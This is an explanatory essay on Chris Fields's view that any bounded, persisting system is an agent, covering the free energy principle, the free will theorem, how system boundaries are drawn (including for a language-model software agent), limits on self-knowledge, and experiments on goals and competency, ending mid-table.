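# Chris Fields on what counts as an agent, and what follows for artificial agents

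## Why Fields counts every bounded, persisting system as an agent

In ordinary use, an agent is something that acts, such as a person or an animal, but researchers disagree about what else counts. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, reserve the word for systems that can model the world, use the model to compare possible actions and reliably carry out the best of them. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence uses a broader definition that includes thermostats. The physicist Chris Fields defines the word even more broadly, applying it to any system that keeps a boundary with its environment over time and that one can describe as predicting and acting across that boundary. Both a cell and a rock meet this condition, although there is almost nothing to study in a rock's agency.

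Fields took a degree in physics in 1977 and a doctorate in philosophy in 1985, according to the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts University, where he works with the biologist Michael Levin. In *Discussion*, an episode of the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, he recalls going from philosophy to the Human Genome Project, then spending a long time in the private sector doing no science. He calls himself a lapsed physicist, philosopher and molecular biologist. His other regular collaborators include the mathematician James Glazebrook and the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who originated the free energy principle. Much of Fields's recent work restates that principle in terms of quantum theory.

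### The free energy principle

A living cell is constantly hit by molecules and heat from the fluid around it, and if it did nothing in response, it would soon become part of that fluid. The free energy principle is a mathematical description of what any lasting thing must do to stay distinct from its surroundings. It starts by dividing the world into an inside, an outside and a boundary. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) splits the boundary into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and control states, through which the inside affects the outside. Together these states form a Markov blanket, which means that, given the state of the blanket, the inside carries no further information about the outside. In a cell, the blanket is the membrane with its receptors and channels.

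Everything that reaches the inside has to come through the boundary, so a system that lasts must have internal states that suit what tends to arrive there. One can read those internal states as encoding predictions about the environment, and the set of predictions is the system's generative model. Free energy, F, measures how badly the predictions fit:

F = KL[q(h) ‖ p(h|s)] − ln p(s)

Here h is the hidden state of the outside and s is what reaches the boundary. q(h) is the belief that the internal states currently encode, and p(h|s) is the belief Bayes' rule would give after s arrives. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures the gap between these two beliefs and is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The last term, −ln p(s), is the surprise, which is large when s is improbable under the model. Because the gap cannot be negative, free energy is never less than the surprise.

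Suppose food is either near a cell or far from it, with equal probability, and that a receptor fires with probability 0.9 if the food is near and 0.1 if it is far. The receptor fires. Its overall chance of firing was 0.5, so the surprise is −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats (the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). If the cell's internal states still encode a fifty-fifty belief, the gap is 0.51 and F is about 1.20. Shifting to the correct belief, 0.9 for "near", closes the gap and lowers F to 0.69, which is the surprise. Shifting the wrong way, to 0.1 for "near", would raise F to 2.45. Changing beliefs can't lower F below 0.69, so to lower it further the cell has to act, by moving to where it will receive signals that its model makes likely. Active inference is this combination of revising beliefs and acting on the world.

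The cell does not have to calculate any of this. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), a paper on product design, calls the principle a descriptive equivalence, an "as-if" formulation that restates physical dynamics as inference.

### From particles to Bayesian agents

Fields and Levin (2025), in *Life, its origin, and its distribution*, combine the free energy principle with a theorem in the foundations of quantum mechanics. The mathematicians Conway and Kochen proved in *The Free Will Theorem* (2006) that if experimenters have a small amount of free will, elementary particles have some too. A choice or a response is "free" here only in the sense that it is not a function of anything that happened earlier.

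The sharper version of the proof, in *The Strong Free Will Theorem* (Conway and Kochen, 2008), rests on three axioms. Under SPIN, measuring the squared spin of a certain kind of particle along three perpendicular directions always gives two 1s and one 0. Under TWIN, physicists can prepare pairs of these particles so that measurements along the same direction give the same answer, however far apart the particles are. Under MIN, if the two measurements happen too far apart for light to pass between them in time, each experimenter can freely choose a direction, and neither particle's response depends on the other experimenter's choice.

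Suppose that earlier events did fix the responses. By MIN, the second particle's response would then depend only on the direction in which it is measured, so a table could list a 0 or a 1 for every direction. By TWIN, the same table must hold for the first particle, and by SPIN, it must show two 1s and one 0 for any three mutually perpendicular directions. But Kochen and Ernst Specker had already shown that no such table can exist, and 33 directions are enough to produce the contradiction, so earlier events did not fix the responses.

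Fields and Levin take this to mean that local causes never fully determine the behaviour of any physical system. They then apply the free energy principle to an isolated universe U, split into a system S and everything else, E. The principle applies if S and E are separable (not entangled), meaning that their joint state is the product of their individual states. Each side must also be large enough to have internal states that the other does not interact with directly, and the interaction between them must be weak. In quantum theory the dynamics of U are the sum H_S + H_E + H_SE, where H_S and H_E describe the dynamics within S and E, and H_SE describes their interaction. Because U is isolated, Fields and Levin set the total to zero, which gives H_S + H_E = −H_SE. As long as the dynamics on both sides stay within bounds, the exchange across the boundary does too, and the boundary persists.

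One can therefore treat the internal dynamics of S as an ongoing prediction that the exchange will stay within those bounds, and any departure from it as free energy. Keeping free energy low is then formally the same as what Fields and Levin call Bayesian satisficing, which means settling for beliefs and actions that are good enough. The same description fits E, whose environment is S. Fields and Levin conclude that every complex system that persists is a Bayesian agent, and they use "agent" for anything that satisfies both the theorem and the principle.

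Fields and Levin argue that no sharp boundary separates living from nonliving systems. Self-regulation, learning and energy dissipation all follow from the free energy principle, at least in some minimal form, so none of them can distinguish living systems. Computers do not maintain or reproduce themselves, but Fields and Levin answer that this does not set them apart from life, since viruses and DNA also need an environment that supplies their parts and energy, and most domestic animals depend on people to survive and breed.

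### How much the free will theorem adds

The theorem assumes that the experimenters choose freely. In the interview *The Physics of Free Will*, Fields glosses the 2006 result as "If anything has free will, everything does", and he takes the later paper to drop the "if". Fields and Levin read it the same way. But the MIN axiom still assumes the experimenters' free choice, and Conway and Kochen still introduce the strengthened theorem with the words "if indeed we humans have free will". They also grant that determinism is formally consistent, since a determinist can hold that the universe fixed the experimenters' choices from the start. *Constraints on determinism* (2014) presents the theorem as a conflict between determinism, the freedom of the settings, the irrelevance of the distant setting, and the observed outcomes. At least one of these must be given up, but the mathematics doesn't determine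 which.

Even if we grant that particles are free, their freedom may be no more than chance. Goldstein, Tausk and colleagues (2009), in *What Does the Free Will Theorem Actually Prove?*, point out that the proof rules out only deterministic models. The ordinary quantum probabilities satisfy all three axioms. The first particle gives each of its three possible results a third of the time, whatever the distant experimenter does, and the second gives a 1 two thirds of the time. Conway and Kochen had replied to this kind of objection that all the random numbers could be drawn in advance, which would turn a chance model into a deterministic one. Goldstein and colleagues show that this breaks MIN, because which list of numbers to use would depend on both experimenters' choices. They seem to be right about this, so a particle whose response is pure chance counts as "free" in the theorem's sense.

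That is too little for agency as most people understand it. Fields and Levin accept that one may call the behaviour random, but say that doing so still concedes some autonomy, which is all they need for the bottom of the scale. The proof still fits awkwardly with Fields's own test of separability. Each twin is entangled with the other, so by that test neither is a distinct system, and only the pair could be an agent. Conway and Kochen come close to saying this when they write that the pair makes the free decision jointly.

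Fields also argues for autonomy without the theorem. If two systems are separable, what happens inside one is independent of what happens inside the other, so each responds to its inputs in its own way. His argument therefore depends mostly on the free energy principle, and the theorem mainly answers the objection that everything below the level of life is deterministic.

Adlam and colleagues argue that agency needs classical resources. An agent in their sense has to copy information from its environment to build a model, then copy the model to try out different actions. Quantum theory rules out copying unknown quantum states, so a purely quantum system can in general do neither. Fields would accept part of this. He holds that the notion of action is itself classical, since to act is to do one thing and not another, and in his physics systems exchange classical information at their boundaries.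 He and Adlam's group still disagree about whether a system that cannot weigh alternatives counts as an agent.

### Whether something is an agent, and how much of one

Under Fields's definition, a system either is an agent or is not, and nearly any object one would ordinarily name is one. The definition excludes parts that are entangled with their surroundings, things too small to have an inside, and things too brief to count as persisting over the period of interest. How an investigator finds a system's boundary in a real case is a separate problem.

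The other question is how much of an agent a thing is, and here the answers vary widely. Fields and Levin call electrons and rocks "negligibly cognitive". They consider macromolecules and cells significantly cognitive, because these correct errors, learn and remember, and they rank octopuses, humans and ecosystems higher still. The theory does not determine these rankings. Fields and Levin leave both the kind and the degree of cognition to experiment, using methods from the study of goals and competence. Much of the shock of "a rock is an agent" comes from mistaking an answer to the yes-or-no question for an answer about degree.

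The definition also leaves several other matters open. One is consciousness. Fields and Levin note that their argument is compatible with panpsychism, the view that everything has some form of experience, but does not require it, because neither the theorem nor the free energy principle is a theory of consciousness. Another is autopoiesis, a system's continual production and repair of its own parts. In *The Physics of Free Will* Fields says that molecules compute although they cannot rebuild themselves, and that his laptop computes a great deal without being autopoietic. (He is not always so strict. In conversation he has also said that anything that persists must "effectively be autopoietic", by which he seems to mean only that it keeps up some structure.)

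Intelligence is a separate concept. *Mind Everywhere*, a 2026 account of Levin's framework, follows William James in defining it as the capacity to achieve a goal by different means. The same account defines an agent more narrowly than Fields does, as a system able to promote its goals, which would exclude many of his minimal agents.

Fields gives brains no special place on the scale. In *Minimal physicalism as a scale-free substrate for cognition and consciousness*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2021) base their account of cognition on quantum information theory alone, assuming only that the systems involved are finite and separable. Any physical interaction then amounts to an exchange of answers to yes-or-no questions, each of which takes energy, and none of this is specific to neurons. The biological argument is that neurons are cells specialised for communication, and that neither they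 nor brains introduced any fundamentally new molecular or electrical mechanism.

The bacterium *E. coli* shows what cognition without neurons can look like. A signalling protein switches the cell's motor between running straight and tumbling, depending on whether the share of the protein that carries a phosphate group is above or below a default level. That default is the cell's standard for telling good conditions from bad. The bacterium has no known way to work out the angle between one run and the next, so Fields and colleagues infer that it doesn't register that the space it moves through has three dimensions.

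Continuity of mechanism supports the claim that brains are not a different kind of thing. It does not make them ordinary in degree, and Fields and colleagues themselves predict that the complexity of experience grows with the number of internal compartments a system has. (In that paper they also find no clear point below which organisms lack experience altogether, a further claim that one can reject while keeping the account of agency.)

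### The objection that everything is an agent

*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) gives a recent version of the objection that a word true of everything seems to explain nothing. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all show stable or recurrent behaviour, but the standards that govern their persistence have different origins. A thermostat's set point comes from whoever installed it, while a cell's comes from its own organisation. If an observer may call anything with a preferred state an agent, the word can no longer mark this difference. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat the Markov blanket as a modelling tool and reserve agency for systems that rebuild themselves and adjust how they interact with their environment in anticipation of changes.

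This criticism of the bare definition succeeds. Fields and Levin themselves say that one can state the free energy principle in "obviously tautological form": whatever stays distinct from its environment behaves in a way that keeps it distinct. If we have already seen that a candle flame lasts, we learn nothing more about candles from being told that a candle satisfies the principle.

Fields and Levin answer the charge of useless wordplay by treating agency as a matter of degree. For them, a system's place on the spectrum of agency reflects how much one gains by using the tools of behavioural and cognitive science on it. Placing a tissue on the spectrum is useful if training it with rewards changes what it does and a chemical description alone would not have suggested trying this. Using these tools on a rock gains nothing. Agency is comparable to mass in this respect, since every ordinary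 object has mass and the useful information is how much it has.

Physicists have a settled procedure for measuring mass, but agency in Fields's sense has no single scale, and different tests may rank the same two systems differently. A scale of degree also does not fully answer López-Díaz and Gershenson, because they are asking about a difference in kind, namely whose standards the system keeps to. The examples of viruses and domestic animals weaken their distinction without removing it. A cow that depends on a farmer for feed still turns that feed into its own tissue, and no thermostat does anything like that. Fields can accommodate the difference, since he leaves kind as well as degree to experiment, but experiments on particular systems have to establish it because it does not follow from his definition.

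### Bach's mechanical floor

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach sets a higher threshold for agency than Fields does. In the Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Conversation between Joscha Bach, Chris Fields, and Michael Levin* (dated June 3, 2024 on the *Conversations and Guests* page of Levin's website), Bach compares particles to vortices in a bathtub. Nothing wants the vortices to form; they are the patterns that remain after the other waves have died away. Bach calls this lowest level "just mechanical". Molecules are slightly more elaborate, because they spring back into shape after being squeezed. For Bach, agency is the control of future states, and cells are the first clear agents because they model possible futures and steer among them. He allows that a storm system on Jupiter might have become an agent before cells did. There would be reason to think so if a long simulation could not explain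 the storm's behaviour without assuming memory and a model of the future.

Fields agrees that planning for the future requires some complexity, and that a cell, or a bounded set of chemical pathways, is probably the smallest intelligence that anyone can currently understand. He declines to say where the complexity starts. Something that looks like a simple particle at human scales may be very complicated at its own energy scale, and physicists cannot observe whether anything there interacts as agents do. He thinks it risky to assume that a theory that predicts observations at human scales also describes what happens at much smaller ones.

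That is a reason to withhold judgement about the bottom level, but it isn't evidence of agency there. Bach's view has the advantage of matching what anyone can currently test. In practice the two views are close. Fields says the ideal test would measure a system's ability to operate on its environment for its own future benefit, which is very nearly Bach's definition. Bach thinks agency begins at a point that Fields places some way up the scale.

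## Deciding where a system's boundary lies

Before asking how much of an agent a cell or a computer program is, an investigator has to say which parts of the world belong to it. The free energy principle includes a statistical test for boundaries, which Fields has restated in quantum terms. Both versions test a division that the investigator has already proposed, and for many systems more than one division passes.

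### The classical test

A boundary passes the classical test if it is a Markov blanket, which means that it accounts for every statistical link between the inside and the outside:

p(outside, inside | boundary) = p(outside | boundary) × p(inside | boundary)

Suppose a room is equally likely to be warm or cold, a thermostat's sensor reads it correctly nine times in ten, and the thermostat's memory copies the sensor correctly nine times in ten. If we know only that the room is warm, the probability that the memory holds "warm" is 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If we know that the sensor reads "warm", the probability is 0.9, whether the room is warm or cold. The room and the memory are correlated only through the sensor.

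Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, apply the test to a system's whole history over some period. They also sharpen the split between sensory states and active (or control) states by requiring that the inside does not directly affect the sensory states and the outside does not directly affect the active ones. The thermostat's sensor is sensory, and the switch that turns on the heater is active. If damp from the room corrupted the memory chip, the test would fail, because the room would affect the inside by a route that the proposed boundary leaves out. The investigator would have to add that route to the boundary or draw the boundary elsewhere.

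### The quantum test

Fields, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *A free energy principle for generic quantum systems*, replace conditional independence with separability, so the joint state of a system A and its environment B has to factor: |AB⟩ = |A⟩|B⟩. To measure how far a state is from factoring, physicists write it as a sum of matched pairs, each joining one state of A to one state of B with a weight α_i, and compute the entanglement entropy:

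S = −Σ |α_i|² log₂ |α_i|²

If a single pair is enough, S is zero and the state factors. If S is positive, A and B are entangled, and measurements on one are not independent of measurements on the other. Interacting systems become more entangled over time, so in practice the condition holds only approximately and for a while. It requires a weak interaction and a period of interest that is short compared with the time entanglement takes to build up.

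In the classical version, the boundary is made of parts of the world, such as a cell's receptors. In the quantum version, the boundary belongs to neither side. One can picture it as a row of quantum bits that A and B take turns writing and reading. Each one's actions are therefore the other's sensations.

A's internal dynamics determine how it uses the bits in the row. It may use some as observations and some as memory, and draw energy from the rest without reading them. Fields and colleagues call a system that divides its boundary in this way a nontrivial agent, and one that treats every bit alike a trivial agent. B cannot detect how A has divided the row, because the division does not affect their interaction. Two observers can therefore agree on where a system's boundary lies without knowing what the system attends to. Fields and Glazebrook's book *Distributed Information and Computation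 in Generic Quantum Systems* (2025) covers the approach and includes chapters on how several agents interact and how much of neuroscience is just physics.

### One system divided in two ways

Whether a state factors depends on how one divides the system, as an example with two quantum bits can show. In the state (00 + 11)/√2, a measurement is equally likely to find both bits at 0 or both at 1. Written in terms of the two bits, the state needs two matched pairs, 00 and 11, each with weight 1/√2, so S = −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit. That is the most entanglement two quantum bits can have. By Fields's test, neither bit is a system in its own right.

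Two other yes-or-no properties describe the same pair equally well. Parity records whether the bits match or differ, and phase records whether a plus or a minus sign joins the two terms:

| | Plus | Minus |
|---|---|---|
| **Match** | (00 + 11)/√2 | (00 − 11)/√2 |
| **Differ** | (01 + 10)/√2 | (01 − 10)/√2 |

In this description the original state is "match" together with "plus". One pair with weight 1 is enough, so S = 0, and parity and phase are separable even though the physical state has not changed. Conversely, the state (00 + 10)/√2 has no entanglement between the bits, since the second bit is definitely 0, but it has 1 bit of entanglement between parity and phase.

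Zanardi (2001), in *Virtual Quantum Subsystems*, showed that such divisions are available in general and that none has a superior status until one adds further physical assumptions. Zanardi, Lidar and Lloyd, in *Quantum tensor product structures are observable-induced*, work through the parity-and-phase case. (They also write that plain states such as 00 become entangled in the new division. This seems to be a slip, because 00 is "match" together with an equal superposition of plus and minus, which factors.)

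For Zanardi, the operations that someone can actually carry out determine how a system is divided into subsystems. A laboratory that can measure and control each bit separately should treat the bits as the subsystems. In some designs for quantum computers, however, it is easier to control the interaction between two electron spins than to control either spin alone, and there parity and phase can serve just as well as the subsystems. *Symmetry, Structure, and Emergent Subsystems* (2018) describes how much freedom there is in choosing the division. For any pure state, one can find measurements that show as much or as little entanglement as the system's size allows, but only with complete control of the system.

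Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, also hold that entanglement depends on the observer. The free energy principle applies to a system and its environment under any description in which they are separable. A system's boundary is therefore relative to an observer, where an observer is any physical system that exchanges information with it.

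What an observer can measure and control is a physical fact, so an observer with a given set of instruments can't draw a system's boundary just anywhere. But two observers with different instruments may draw different boundaries and both be right. This makes Fields's definition of an agent relative too, because something keeps a boundary over time only under a particular description.

### Three boundaries for a language-model agent

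Suppose a company uses a language-model agent to repair its software. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A program around it passes it requests, runs the commands it writes, returns the results, and saves notes for later. The system's boundary could be drawn in at least three places. Comparing them is an application of Fields's theory, not his own analysis.

| Boundary drawn around | Sensory states | Active states | Internal states | What persists |
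|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights and computation | The tokens in the current input | The next token, or the probabilities for it | The weights, and the activations computed from the input | The weights; activations are temporary |
| One running session with its context | Messages and tool results as they arrive | Replies and commands to tools | The weights and activations, plus the transcript so far, including any private reasoning | The transcript, until the session ends |
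| The whole deployment | Users' requests, data from outside services, operators' changes | Messages to people, changes to outside software | The model, all running sessions, the tools and the stored notes | The notes and the arrangement of parts, even if the operator replaces the model |

The same item can be outside one boundary and inside another. The transcript is part of the model's environment, but it is the session's memory. A note saved last week is part of the session's environment but is inside the deployment.

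The quantum test does not choose between the three, because in the ordinary engineering description every part holds a definite string of bits, and such states factor however one groups the parts. The classical test is more informative, but its results depend on what the investigator holds fixed. Training has filled the model's weights with information about the world. If the investigator treats the weights as unknown, then learning which city is Australia's capital provides information about them that the current input does not, and the boundary around the model fails the test. The boundary passes if the investigator takes the weights as given and asks only about the activations, which depend on the weights and the input.

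The session passes if the investigator has listed every channel. It fails if the investigator has left out a file that it and another session both read and write. The deployment is the hardest to test, because operators rewrite its instructions, users may edit its notes, and some of its tools may also serve unrelated users. A search engine that millions of people use is hard to count as part of one company's agent, because all of those people affect it too.

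Nested boundaries are normal in this theory. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, describe organisms as layers of nested blankets, and *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* calls the limits of a blanket "essentially relative and variable". For the software agent, the choice of boundary should depend on the question. Someone should look at the model to learn why a particular word came out, at the session to learn how one repair went wrong, and at the deployment to learn whether an instruction will still have an effect next month. Mixing up these levels leads to mistakes. For example, if a stored note restates a task at the start of every session, the deployment may work on that task for months, but the model's weights contain no record of it.

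### Is the boundary in the world or in the model?

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that the literature on the free energy principle mistakes a feature of models for a feature of the world. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as a property of graphs that show which variables depend on which. These "Pearl blankets", as Bruineberg and colleagues call them, are like contour lines, which help people read a map but don't exist on the mountain. "Friston blankets" are supposed to be real boundaries between organisms and their surroundings. Bruineberg and colleagues hold that the mathematics alone cannot justify moving from Pearl blankets to Friston blankets.

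Their main example is a simulation that Friston published in 2013, in which particles influence one another over short distances in a fluid. Friston recorded which particles affected which, took the eight most densely connected ones as the inside, and traced the blanket around them. The blanket particles surrounded the inside like a cell membrane. But the record included only electrochemical influences and left out the Newtonian forces that were also acting, and a different threshold for what counts as a connection would have produced a different graph. Since the influences act only at short range, the blanket particles would also be expected to lie close around the inside.

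A second example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer and the patient's own motor command can both activate the same neurons in the spine. In Pearl's graphs, a variable's blanket contains its direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. If we take the motor command as the inside, the hammer is another cause of its effect, so the hammer is part of the patient's blanket. Similarly, if the software agent shares a file with a human programmer, the programmer's edits are part of the agent's blanket. An investigator can redraw the graph in finer detail, but then the blanket depends on how much detail they chose and on what the available data can show.

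Other researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that drawing conclusions about the world from a modelling tool is dangerous, but prefer a continuum of interpretations to a sharp split. Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, challenge the criticism from a realist position. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) goes further than Bruineberg and colleagues and argues that Friston blankets would not achieve what their proponents want even if one accepted them. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) points out that anything that learns from its own actions has to represent where it ends and the world begins, and concludes that the blanket depends on the observer.

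Proponents of the principle also have a mathematical answer to the worry that Markov blankets are rare. According to *On Bayesian mechanics* (2023), essentially all physical systems have them, and for a very general class of random systems the probability of finding one approaches 1 as the system grows. But if nearly every large system contains blankets, finding one around the session or the deployment is weak evidence that it is the right place to draw the boundary.

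The criticism weakens Fields's position less than that of people who treat a blanket as a physical surface. Fields and colleagues describe the boundary as an abstract mathematical construct and accept that it depends on a description, so they cannot use it to show that a system is an agent independently of anyone's description.

Guénin--Carlut (2026), in *A Tale of Two Principles*, argues that Fields's version and Friston's are different but complementary theories. Friston starts with a fixed set of possible states and finds a blanket among them. Fields defines the boundary by the information that crosses it, and that information depends on the standards the system uses to read its surroundings. A bacterium, for instance, responds to its chemical surroundings as good or bad, and "good" is not a quantity that a chemist could measure. On this relational reading, the bacterium's own organisation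 helps determine its boundary states.

The bacterium also has to work to keep the boundary. In Fields's theory, if prediction error fell to zero, the system and its environment would become entangled and no longer count as two things. Guénin--Carlut concludes that a system must spend energy to remain a separate channel of information. That partially answers Bruineberg and colleagues, since a boundary that a system builds and spends energy to maintain is more than a feature of a scientist's model.

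The answer is weaker for computers. Guénin--Carlut notes that a computer can easily identify what it is measuring, because each step reads the data that the previous step left in memory. People decide what counts as relevant information when they write the software, encode the inputs and interpret the outputs. This applies fairly well to the model on its own. But an agent that chooses which files to open and which notes to keep decides some of what is relevant while it runs, although within an interface that engineers designed.

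### Choices beyond the boundary

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards. They argue that any attribution of agency rests on four commitments:

- a boundary between the system and its surroundings;
- a set of causal variables, for deciding whether the system is the source of its actions;
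- a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones;
- a standard for which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

Together these form a reference frame, and the same thermostat may be an agent in one frame and not in another. They cite Nan Jiang's work on where to draw the boundary of a learning program built from a neural network. The boundary could enclose the whole network and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers, and quantities such as the best possible policy change with the choice. The same issue arises for a language model. If the boundary includes the random-number generator, the model chooses words; otherwise the model only produces probabilities, and something in its environment chooses.

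Fields needs only the boundary to decide whether something is an agent, and the other three commitments mostly concern how much of an agent it is. The two accounts differ most clearly over the source of action. For Fields, a separable system always responds to its inputs in its own way. Abel and colleagues say it may be better not to count a wall as the source of its own fall when a wrecking ball knocks it down. Their account fits ordinary judgement better, but it requires a further choice about which causes to include.

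Abel and colleagues call all of these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Zanardi's subsystems depend on which operations are available, and the available operations are not arbitrary. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that one might select frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour. Their argument is philosophical so far, and they leave a proof and a formal definition of a frame to later work.

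### What a system can report about itself

Fields and colleagues prove a theorem that limits how far we can avoid these choices by asking the system where it ends and what it wants. The theorem is about quantum reference frames, the physical standards inside a system that give meaning to what it reads from its boundary, much as a metre stick gives meaning to a length. A system cannot use any of its frames to find out how large that frame or its other frames are, how much of the boundary they cover, or everything they do with their inputs. It also cannot discover the size or full behaviour of a frame in another system, and one component of a system cannot discover them for another component.

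The proof relies on the fact that a frame that reads m bits of the boundary needs more than m bits of machinery to process them. In the simplest case, a decision tree, the requirement grows as m² log₂ m, so a frame that reads 8 bits needs about 192 bits of machinery and cannot observe all of it through those 8 bits. Adding a second component to monitor the first doesn't help, because the second receives only what crosses the boundary between them and cannot observe all of its own machinery either. Fields and colleagues conclude that no number of supervising layers can give a system a complete model of itself, and that the system cannot verify from the inside the model it has.

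They apply this to a neural network in training. A control signal switches the network between processing its task and updating its weights, but the network has no access to the function it computes or to its own architecture. It cannot represent which mode it is in, though an outside observer may be able to tell from its outputs. They expect that networks that explain themselves will confabulate, as people do.

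The theorem rules out complete self-knowledge but allows much accurate self-description. A system that cannot count its 192 parts can still be told the number and store it in just 8 bits. Fields and colleagues likewise say that systems can learn models of themselves under supervision from the environment. A language-model session can correctly list its tools and repeat its instructions if both are in its context. But it cannot tell from the context alone whether the deployment will keep a record of the conversation, or whether its account of why it chose a repair matches the computation that produced the choice.

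Fields and colleagues also infer that the environment can judge better than the system itself how large a goal the system can pursue. This does not follow from the theorem alone, since under the theorem outsiders cannot have full knowledge either. Outsiders still have a practical advantage, because they can run the same agent many times, remove a tool or delete its notes, and compare what it does. An agent's statement about its own boundary or goals is one more output to compare with those results. It deserves more trust when it concerns input the agent has received than when it concerns the agent's own workings.

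## Working out a system's goals and how competent it is

Once investigators have settled on a boundary, they need to find out what the system inside it tends to bring about, and how reliably. Fields and Levin (2022), in *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, treat both as questions about movement through a space, meaning any set of states together with a measure of how far apart they are. Examples include ordinary physical space, the possible shapes of a body (anatomical space), the possible chemical and electrical states of its cells (physiological space) and the possible patterns of gene activity (transcriptional space). A goal is a region of such a space that the system returns to after something moves it away. Competency is how well the system reaches that region from different starting points and despite obstacles.

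If a salamander loses part of a leg, its cells regrow the missing part and stop when the leg is complete, wherever the cut was. The complete leg is a goal in anatomical space. "Goal" here means only a target state that the system has some ability to reach, so the term doesn't imply that the cells picture a leg.

### Tadpoles and flatworms

As a tadpole turns into a frog, its eyes, jaws and other facial organs move to new places. To test whether each organ simply travels a fixed distance in a fixed direction, experimenters produced tadpoles with scrambled faces. The tadpoles became largely normal frogs, whereas fixed movements would have left their faces scrambled. The organs took routes they never take in ordinary development, and some overshot and came back.

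Fields and Levin's other main case is the planarian, a flatworm, in a barium solution. Barium blocks the potassium channels that nerve cells need, and the worm's head quickly degenerates. If the rest of the worm stays in the solution, it grows a new head that barium does not harm. The new head differs from an ordinary one in the activity of only a handful of genes. Planarians do not encounter barium in the wild, so they are unlikely to have evolved a specific response to it, and their cells are replaced too slowly to find the right genes by random trial and selection.

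Nobody knows how the cells do it. Fields and Levin suggest that the cells may respond to a change in voltage across their membranes, which both barium and more familiar kinds of stress cause. If so, the cells had far fewer possible gene patterns to search through than it appears, and their skill was in treating a new problem as a case of an old one.

### Testing for a goal

The two cases suggest a general procedure:

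1. Choose a space and a way of measuring distance in it.
2. Propose a region of that space as the goal.
3. Move the system away from the region or block its usual route, preferably in a way that it has not met before.
4. Compare what happens with two predictions, one from the proposed goal and one from a simpler mechanism.

Fields and Levin call statements about goals "engineering claims", to be judged by how much prediction and control they provide. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, describes how to control different systems. To change what a mechanical clock does, someone has to alter its parts. They can change what a thermostat does by resetting the target temperature, without knowing how the heating works. A trainer can change an animal's behaviour with rewards while knowing even less about how it works inside, and an argument may be enough to change what a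 person does. The right description of a system is the one that gives the most prediction and control for the effort and knowledge it requires.

Observation can't replace the third step, because the fixed-distance account and the goal-based account predict the same frog from an undisturbed tadpole. In the conversation with Bach and Fields on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, Levin says more generally that researchers need experiments that perturb a system. This requirement rules out firm conclusions about Jupiter's storms for now, but not about droplets made of three chemicals, which can find their way around a maze.

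A poor choice of space can hide a system's competence completely. A piece of flatworm in barium solution stays in place, so tracking its position shows nothing of interest. Tracking its shape shows that it loses its head and grows a new one, but only measurements of gene activity show how few changes it needed to cope with the barium. Fields and Levin think people often make this mistake because human senses are directed outwards. They argue that if we could feel our own blood chemistry, we would readily recognise the liver and pancreas as competent agents.

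### Detours in sorting algorithms

In living tissue, an undiscovered mechanism might always explain an apparent goal. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, therefore applied the procedure to a system whose rules are all known. They took three standard methods for sorting numbers and gave each number, or "cell", its own copy of the rule in place of a central controller. Under the bubble rule, a cell swaps places with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. Under the insertion rule, a cell moves only left, and only once everything to its left is in order. Under the selection rule, a cell has a target position, initially the far left. It moves there unless a smaller number already holds that position, in which case its target shifts one place to the right.

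The disturbance was to freeze up to three cells. Some frozen cells could not start a move but could still be pushed by others, while the rest could not move at all. Zhang and colleagues ran each condition 100 times and counted the cells still out of order at the end:

| Rule and type of frozen cell | 1 frozen | 2 frozen | 3 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble, movable by others | 0 | 0.8 | 2.64 |
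| Selection, movable by others | 2.24 | 4.36 | 13.24 |
| Bubble, immovable | 1.91 | 3.72 | 5.37 |
| Selection, immovable | 1.0 | 1.96 | 2.91 |

All three rules left fewer errors than their centrally controlled versions. But the bubble rule did better than the selection rule with one kind of obstacle and worse with the other, so anyone making a claim about competency has to say which disturbance they mean.

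Zhang and colleagues were most interested in detours. William James had noted that two magnets separated by a piece of wood never go around it, whereas people will move away from a goal to reach it. To look for similar detours, Zhang and colleagues tracked "sortedness", the share of numbers larger than the one to their left. Whenever sortedness fell and then rose, they subtracted the fall from the rise and divided by the fall. A score of 0.24 means that the gain was 24% larger than the loss before it. For the bubble rule, the average score was 0.24 with no frozen cells, then 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. For the insertion rule it went from 1.1 to 1.19, and for the selection rule there was no clear trend.

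A system that moves at random also goes backwards at times, so the trend matters more than the scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bubble and insertion rules backtrack more when some cells are defective, although the code never checks whether a neighbour is frozen or whether a move has helped.

This conclusion depends heavily on how one measures distance. Suppose four cells follow the bubble rule, with none of them frozen:

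| Order | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 75% | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 100% | 0 |

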